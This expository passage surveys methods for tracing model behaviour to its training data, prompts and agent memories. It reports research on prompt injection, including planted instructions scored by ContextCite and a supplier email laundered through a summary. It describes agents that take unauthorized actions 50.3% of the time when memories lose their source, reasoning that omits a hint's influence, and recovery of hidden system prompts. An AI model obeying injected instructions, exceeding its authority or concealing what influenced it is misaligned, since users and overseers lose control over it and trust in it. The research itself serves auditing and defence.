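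Single training examples left a much weaker trace. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. For instance, one stage might include a question about when a person was born, and the other a question about their job. A classifier could identify which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it couldn't do so at all.

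A group's position along the line mostly reflects how recently the model trained on it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the most recent end. To build such a classifier, an investigator must already know when the model learned some of the names. This requirement may be avoidable, because the lines from four separate fine-tuning runs were roughly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a direction found by fine-tuning a model might help to date its original training data, but they haven't tested this.

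### Whether one model descends from another

A developer that kept the order of its training data can use the effect of recency to check whether another company's model is a copy or a fine-tuned version of its own. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, take a random sample of the developer's training sequences and measure the probability that the suspect model gives to each. If the suspect descends from the developer's model, sequences from late in training should have slightly higher probabilities. The test statistic is

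$$\phi = \rho\big(\{\log \mu(x_i) - \log \mu_0(x_i)\},\ \{t_i\}\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation, $\mu(x_i)$ is the suspect model's probability for sequence $x_i$, and $t_i$ is that sequence's place in the training order. The probability $\mu_0(x_i)$ comes from an unrelated reference model, as in the membership tests described earlier. Including it reduced the number of queries they needed by about a factor of ten.

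The developer had shuffled the data at random, so a model unconnected to that training run could match the order only by chance. The false positive rate is therefore known exactly, as it is with a publisher's secret marks.

The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.01, someone who used the probabilities to guess which of two sequences came later would be right about 50.3% of the time. But for $n$ sequences, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a million sequences that is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be ten times the typical chance value. The test can therefore confirm an order that the developer already knows, but the correlations are too weak for anyone to work out an unknown order sequence by sequence.

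Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one they found would arise by chance no more than about once in 100 million tries. Three of the Pythia models gave much weaker results, and all three had become far worse at predicting Pythia's original training text. Someone might therefore be able to evade the test, but only by damaging the model.

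The trace also persisted through further training. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after another 544 billion tokens. In a later version, it was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens, though that test used four times as much text and gave a weaker result.

The test also found an apparent mistake in Pythia's documentation, which lists one model with 2.8 billion weights as trained on the version of the data without duplicates. The model's probabilities instead matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. So the test can reveal that a training log belongs to a different run. It would be unlikely to detect a forged log that replaces a single document, because changing one entry among a million hardly affects the correlation.

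If the developer has only text that the suspect model wrote, the test is more demanding. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens of that text and looks for short sequences it shares with the training data. Another needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer must first retrain the last part of its own model several times on reshuffled data. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested that version mostly on very small models.

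### Reading weights without a comparison

All of these methods compare the model with something the investigator already has:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer's merge list | Proportions of languages, code and other text | Sample text from each category |
| Weights before and after fine-tuning | Proportions of known categories | The original model and labelled samples |
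| Activations before and after fine-tuning | The subject of narrow fine-tuning | The original model |
| Activations of one model | Whether it learned a name early or late | Other names with known dates |
| Token probabilities | Whether it descends from a certain model | That model's training order |

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, November 2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to identify a network's training text without any such comparison. Kundu trained three small language models that predict text one character at a time, one on Python code, one on English Wikipedia, and one on Japanese written in the Latin alphabet. Kundu then removed the parts that convert characters to and from the network's internal numbers, which left about 7.1 million weights. Claude could analyse these weights with its own code but couldn't run the network, and it had no list of possible answers.

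Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, five for each network. It was right in five of them, which is no better than giving the same answer without looking at the weights. Kundu was repeating a study by Takehi and colleagues (2026), who reported that GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in all six attempts on three similar networks. The two studies used different networks, so we can't tell how much of the difference in accuracy is due to the AI models. But Astra's result suggests that weights like these can contain enough information to answer the question.

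Claude found other things in the same weights. In all 15 attempts, it correctly identified the component that each network relied on most to continue repeated patterns. It also estimated that the Python network used the equivalent of about 75 to 100 different characters and the other two used 26 to 38. This was a useful clue about the text, because code uses more symbols than ordinary prose, but Claude decided that the pattern didn't look enough like code. It might have recognized the Python network if it could have compared these estimates with networks trained on known text, though the estimates wouldn't have separated English from Japanese.

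In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude compared two versions of a small Gemma model that had been fine-tuned on the same questions, one to give the correct answer and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Using only the weights, Claude identified the agreeable version in all six attempts. But there were just three such pairs, with two attempts on each, so guessing once per pair would get them all right one time in eight. The difference was also unusually easy to find, because on many questions the agreeable version only had to copy a letter or number from the prompt.

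## Can the influence of a lost prompt or context be reconstructed?

A prompt does not change a model's weights. If someone saved the prompt, an investigator can measure its influence much more easily than a training document's, by deleting a passage and running the same model again. If nobody saved it, the investigator first has to recover the text from whatever survives, such as the model's internal activations, its output probabilities or its answer.

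### Removing passages

Testing every sentence of a long article separately takes one run per sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that usually needs fewer. It keeps a random half or so of the sentences and computes the probability $p$ that the model would still produce the original statement. After repeating this with other random selections, it fits a linear model to the log-odds:

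$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the run kept sentence $i$ and 0 if it didn't, and $w_i$ is that sentence's score.

In one example, a Llama model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough to score every sentence. Normally 32 equations can't determine 98 unknown scores, but the fitting procedure penalizes large scores, which pushes most of them to zero, so it works when only a few sentences matter. In this example two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

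A sentence with a high score helped cause the statement but may not support it. If a model makes a false claim because it misread a sentence, ContextCite should point to that sentence, whereas a search for supporting evidence might find nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in the context. When the instructions changed the answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

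### Fewer runs for longer prompts

ContextCite has no guarantee of accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that estimates the leave-one-out effect of every token or passage in a prompt, with a guarantee of accuracy under an assumption about the model.

Their method lets a passage be partly present, by scaling down the attention that the model gives to it. Let $u_i$ run from 0 (passage $i$ fully present) to 1 (removed). The effect of removing the passage is then a series:

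$$\text{effect of removing } i = s_i + T_{ii} + \text{higher terms}$$

where $s_i$ is the slope of the behaviour as $u_i$ starts to rise from 0, and $T_{ii}$ corrects for curvature. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all the passages. The curvature corrections are the diagonal entries of a table $T$, whose other entries describe how pairs of passages interact. For 100,000 tokens the table would have ten billion entries, which is too many to compute one at a time.

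Random numbers can pick out the diagonal without anyone computing the whole table. Suppose there are two passages and

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

We choose a sign for each passage, multiply the table by the list of signs, and multiply each result by the sign of its passage. Signs (+, +) give 4 and 3, and signs (+, −) give 2 and 1. The interactions cancel when we average these results, leaving the diagonal, 3 and 2. The software can multiply $T$ by a list of signs in about the time of a few ordinary runs, without writing out the table. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of signs, which lets them estimate the higher terms too. They also directly test the few passages whose estimates are likely to be worst.

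For an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of calls to the model grows as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

For an error of 0.01, this is about 215, ignoring constants, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a hundred thousand. Each call takes longer than an ordinary run. The guarantee holds only if the higher terms shrink fast enough, which is the same kind of stability Gunn assumed for training data.

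There is little evidence so far that real models are stable in this way. Liaw and colleagues tested a Llama model with a billion weights on 12 short paragraphs, one of which contained the answer to a question about a heat-sensitive coating. They directly measured the effect of removing that paragraph and estimated the effects of removing the others. The terms shrank over the first four orders, but they call the experiment a proof of concept and concede that with 12 paragraphs it may be faster to remove each one in turn. The method also needs access to the model's internals, while ContextCite needs only the probability of the answer.

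### Passages that repeat each other

Even an exact leave-one-out score can mislead when two passages state the same fact. Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 95% if it has passage A, passage B or both, and 5% if it has neither:

| Passages kept | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95% | 2.94 |
| A only | 95% | 2.94 |
| B only | 95% | 2.94 |
| Neither | 5% | −2.94 |

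Removing either passage alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero. Fitting a straight line to all four rows gives each passage a score of 2.94, half of the total difference. The Shapley value gives the same split, but the two methods differ when there are more than two copies. In a linear fit to random halves, a copy gets credit only for the runs that removed all the others. With $k$ copies, each one's score is the total divided by $2^{k-1}$, so five copies get a sixteenth each, and the penalty on large scores could reduce them to zero.

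Repetition of this kind is common in long documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that about one in five of the questions they examined about reports, financial filings and papers depended on a fact that also appeared outside the passage marked as the source. In one survey report, the share of voters who had noticed more mudslinging than usual appeared in four places, two of them charts.

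They then masked passages and asked four models the questions again, using inputs that contained at least one copy. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when they masked the marked passage, but became wrong when they masked every copy they had found. An investigator who masked only the marked passage would have wrongly concluded that these answers didn't depend on the document. When a copy was present, ContextCite gave the marked passage about a third of the score it gave comparable passages without copies. The copies together received about as much as one uncopied passage.

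An investigator can reduce the problem by finding the copies and masking them together. Yuan and colleagues automated this, and their method had 78% of the effect of masking every annotated copy. Masking the copies together still can't reveal which one the model used. If copies A and B both state the fact, every combination of removals gives the same results whether the model relied on A or on B.

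Training may have already taught a model what a document says, so removing the document may not change the model's answer. For example, a model would probably say that Warsaw is the capital of Poland even without a document that says so. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing text from the context could separate claims that came from a supplied passage from claims that came from the model's memory. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67 on six models, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the whole context did somewhat better, at 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, tested on one of the models, scored 0.51.

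### Recovering a prompt from activations

Suppose the prompt is gone but someone has a copy of the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each position in the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost never end in the same state, even though many steps inside a transformer discard information on their own.

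In a toy model, let a prompt be two numbered tokens, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the hidden state be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The prompts (1, 2) and (3, 1) give the same state only if $w_1 + 2w_2 = 3w_1 + w_2$, which means $w_2 = 2w_1$. On a graph of all possible weights, this is a single line, so weights chosen at random from a continuous range have zero probability of landing on it.

For a transformer, the weights that make two prompts collide form a more complicated set, but it also has zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues show this using the smoothness of the model's components and the fact that, for any two different prompts, some choice of weights keeps them apart. They also prove that gradient descent doesn't lead the weights into this set, because a training step can distort a region of possible weights but can't reduce it to zero volume. So with probability one, every prompt up to the maximum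 length has its own hidden state at the last position.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 uses 4,096 numbers for each hidden state, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. Specifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. There are therefore more sequences of 3,900 tokens than possible final states, so some sequences must produce the same state. In practice, such collisions seem to be very rare among ordinary prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 text samples, about five billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions. They also found none when the weights were stored with only four or eight bits each.

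Different prompts having different states doesn't by itself provide a way to get from the state to the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, uses the fact that each position's state depends only on the tokens up to that point:

1. Try possible first tokens until one gives the recorded state at position 1.
2. Keep that token, and try possible second tokens until one gives the recorded state at position 2.
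3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

SIPIT recovers a prompt from a model's recorded states one token at a time, so ten tokens of Llama 3.1 text take at most 1.3 million trials, even though there are about $10^{51}$ possible prompts. Using gradients to choose which tokens to try usually limits the search to about 0.2% of the vocabulary. SIPIT recovered every token of 100 GPT-2 prompts, each 20 tokens long and some of them random strings, in an average of 28 seconds. It also recovered all 50 of the ten-token prompts tested on 4-bit versions of two larger models. Recovery still works when the recorded states contain errors, as long as the errors are less than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidate tokens.

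The investigator needs the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. In principle, the final state alone would identify a short prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that to future work. The search also has to be limited to real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that very different inputs can lead to nearly the same output if the input can be any list of numbers.

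A hidden state takes up nearly 4,000 times as much space as its token, so anyone keeping records would save the text. Recovering a prompt from hidden states therefore matters mostly when the states leak or remain in a cache after the text has been deleted. This recovers the whole prompt, including the parts that did not affect the answer, so finding out which parts mattered still requires removing passages and seeing whether the answer changes.

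### Recovering a prompt from probabilities

A model outputs much less information than it computes internally, but a full set of next-token probabilities still reveals a lot about the prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a collection of about 2.3 million prompts and trained a second model to guess each prompt from the probabilities that Llama 2 gave for the first token of its answer. On prompts held back from training, the second model guessed the exact prompt 27% of the time for the base version of Llama 2 and 23% for the chat version.

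Nearly correct reconstructions often had the right structure but the wrong names. For example, one original question was whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* was published, and its reconstruction was about J. D. Salinger, the Pulitzer Prize and *The Catcher in the Rye*.

The guesses were poor unless the second model had nearly all of the 32,000 probabilities. "The" might be the most likely first word of thousands of different answers, so it is little help in guessing the question. A slightly raised probability for some unlikely word can be a better clue.

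Later tokens provide more clues about the prompt, but storing a full set of probabilities for each one takes a lot of space. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by storing only some of them. To compute the probabilities, a model multiplies its last hidden state by a fixed matrix, so the 100,277 log-probabilities of GPT-3.5 Turbo depend on only about 4,600 numbers. Keeping that many log-probabilities is enough to work out the rest.

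The method recovered 51% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly when it used probabilities from 64 steps. On a separate set of programming prompts, it recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. Later steps help partly because chatbots often repeat or paraphrase parts of the question as they answer. Prompts to Llama 3 Instruct were harder to recover, at 33% with 32 steps. System messages, the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots, were harder still. On a scale where 100 means the guess contains exactly the right tokens, guesses for two collections of system messages scored 38 and 34, compared with 89 for ordinary prompts to the same model.

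Nazir and colleagues show that exact probabilities determine the last hidden state up to a fixed linear transformation. Together with Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, this suggests that a short prompt is almost always identifiable from exact probabilities for a single token. If so, reconstruction fails because of the methods used, and better methods could recover more.

Both teams were thinking of a hidden prompt, which an outsider can't see but can still investigate by querying the model. Some commercial services reveal only a few probabilities, and Morris and colleagues showed how to work out the others with many queries. If the prompt no longer exists, the investigator can't run those queries and has only the probabilities that someone saved at the time, and most users save only the text.

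### Recovering a prompt from an answer

Choosing a token discards most of the information in the probabilities. A set of 32,000 probabilities at 16 bits each takes up 512,000 bits, while the chosen token takes up 15. Very different probabilities can also lead to the same answer, since a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% can both write "Yes".

The length of the answer also limits how much of the prompt can be recovered. At four bits per token, an ordinary 25-token prompt contains about 100 bits of information. A yes-or-no answer can supply at most one of those bits on average, and by the data processing inequality, no analysis of the answer can recover the other 99. A long answer could in principle supply enough information, but most of it may be content that any similar question would have produced.

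The table compares results for different kinds of evidence. The tests used different prompts and amounts of training, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Surviving evidence | Model | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at every position (Nikolaou and colleagues) | GPT-2 | 100% |
| Probabilities for 64 tokens (Nazir and colleagues) | Llama 2 Chat | 51% |
| Probabilities for one token (Morris and colleagues) | Llama 2 Chat | 23% |
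| Text of many answers, typically about 64 (Nazir and colleagues) | Llama 2 Chat | 21% |
| Text of one answer (Morris and colleagues) | Llama 2 Chat | 0% |

Many answers to the same prompt are nearly as useful for reconstructing it as one set of probabilities, probably because together they show which answers the model was likely to give. When a prompt has been lost, usually only one answer to it is available.

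A newer method recovers more from that one answer. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write backwards. They had the target model generate text starting from each token in its vocabulary, reversed the order of the tokens, and trained a new model on the result. After brief further training on 400 real prompts with their answers, the new model could read an answer from end to beginning and continue into the prompt.

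On the same 100-point scale of shared tokens, the guesses scored 64 for a small Qwen model but only 12 for Llama 2 Chat. Suhail and colleagues also report an "exact match" of 65 for Qwen, but this can't be the percentage of prompts recovered in full. Every such prompt would score 100 for shared tokens, so the average would be at least 65, not 64.

Their guesses scored much better on similarity of meaning, at 84 for Llama 2 Chat, but even bad guesses tend to score well on this measure. In Morris and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's guesses scored 79 while sharing few tokens with the real prompts.

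Suhail and colleagues also fed the recovered prompts back into the model and often got answers much like the original. This check is useful, but several prompts can pass it, so passing shows only that a prompt could have been the one used.

### When an agent summarizes its own history

AI agents routinely lose context. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, reading files, searching the web and calling other software. When its history gets too long for its context window, the agent often replaces it with a summary written by a language model. The agent's later decisions then depend on the summary, and the original text may be gone.

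Summaries usually lose exact details first. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of a summary that records that the cancer drug erlotinib works against several related enzymes but omits the measurements of how strongly it affects each one. When a summary is written, nobody knows which details will matter later. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, point out that a summary might leave out a user's allergy before anyone asks a question that depends on it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) adds that the model writing the summary can make mistakes, which become permanent unless the original survives.

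A summary can also preserve a claim without recording who made it. Suppose an agent reads an email in which a supplier writes that the user wants all invoices paid without approval. The agent summarizes this as "The user wants invoices paid without approval." The summary could have been identical if the user had given that instruction, so the agent can't tell from the summary whether to obey.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan and Guo (2026) kept a claim and the later task the same and changed only who had made the claim. They tried seven ways of writing memories with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories kept the claim but lost the limits on how the agent was allowed to use it. When agents acted on such memories with no record of the source, they took unauthorized actions 50.3% of the time on average.

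Summaries can add information that no source supplied. *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (2026) studies what happens when an agent translates English messages from people with names such as Taylor Lin and keeps the translations as notes. The message may not reveal whether Taylor is a man or a woman, but many languages have no neutral way to write the note. Once the English original is gone, no one can tell from the note whether Taylor mentioned a gender or the translation added it. The paper proposes checking and rewriting the note while the original is still available.

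Other designs store the source alongside the claim. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each memory with its origin, when and how the agent wrote it, and the evidence that supports it. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which proposes a competing design, reports that among existing systems, Hindsight links each fact to its source, while Mastra keeps no record of sources once it has rewritten its log.

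Such records are easy to lose by accident. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that merged similar lessons from different tasks and rebuilt each merged entry from a fixed list of fields. Any source information not on the list disappeared without warning, including a count of the experiences supporting each lesson and a label that another team relied on. The developers now run an automatic test that checks whether merging preserves this information.

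A summary can also be checked before it replaces the history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) uses a model to look for each entry's source and deletes entries without one. This catches plans and guesses that the agent would otherwise treat as facts.

Keeping the full history makes all of this recoverable, and it needn't make the agent much slower. Zhu and colleagues linked each summary to an unalterable log and had the agent consult the log only when the summary wasn't enough. On a test of questions about long conversations, the agent was 85.1% accurate, compared with 87.3% when it always used the log, and it read 54.1% fewer tokens. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) reports that memories that track their sources improved accuracy on two such tests. Better answers don't prove that the recorded sources are right, but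 with a link and the original text, an investigator can remove the source, rebuild the summary and see whether the agent acts differently.

### Asking the model

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may mention what influenced them. Researchers test whether it does by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and comparing the answers with and without it. If the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning should mention the hint if it is accurate.

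*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an openly available model. It searched the reasoning and the final answer for words that referred to the hint:

| Where the hint was mentioned | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of these cases, but the answer mentioned it in only about 33%. If the prompt were lost, the reasoning would therefore often contain a clue to the hint, while the answer alone usually wouldn't.

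A keyword search is a crude test because a model can mention a hint and claim to ignore it. These figures also cover only cases where the hint made a difference, so they don't show how often models mention hints that had no effect. A planted hint is a single conspicuous remark, and a model may be worse at reporting the influence of a phrase buried in a long document, or of many documents that each had a small effect.

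Reasoning that never mentions a hint can still show the hint's effects. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a model that was asked whether someone could transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model argued that mercury would resist the coin's movement, and answered no. With a hint attributed to a professor, it argued that mercury offers very little resistance, and answered yes. The second argument may accurately describe the steps that led to the answer, even though it omits the reason the model took them.

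*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a way to find where a hint acts. The investigator stops the reasoning after a given sentence, has the model continue it many times, and records how often it reaches each answer. If the share of hinted answers jumps after one sentence, the hint probably acted there, and if it rises a little with every sentence, the hint biased the reasoning steadily. The investigator knows what to look for only because a researcher planted the hint.
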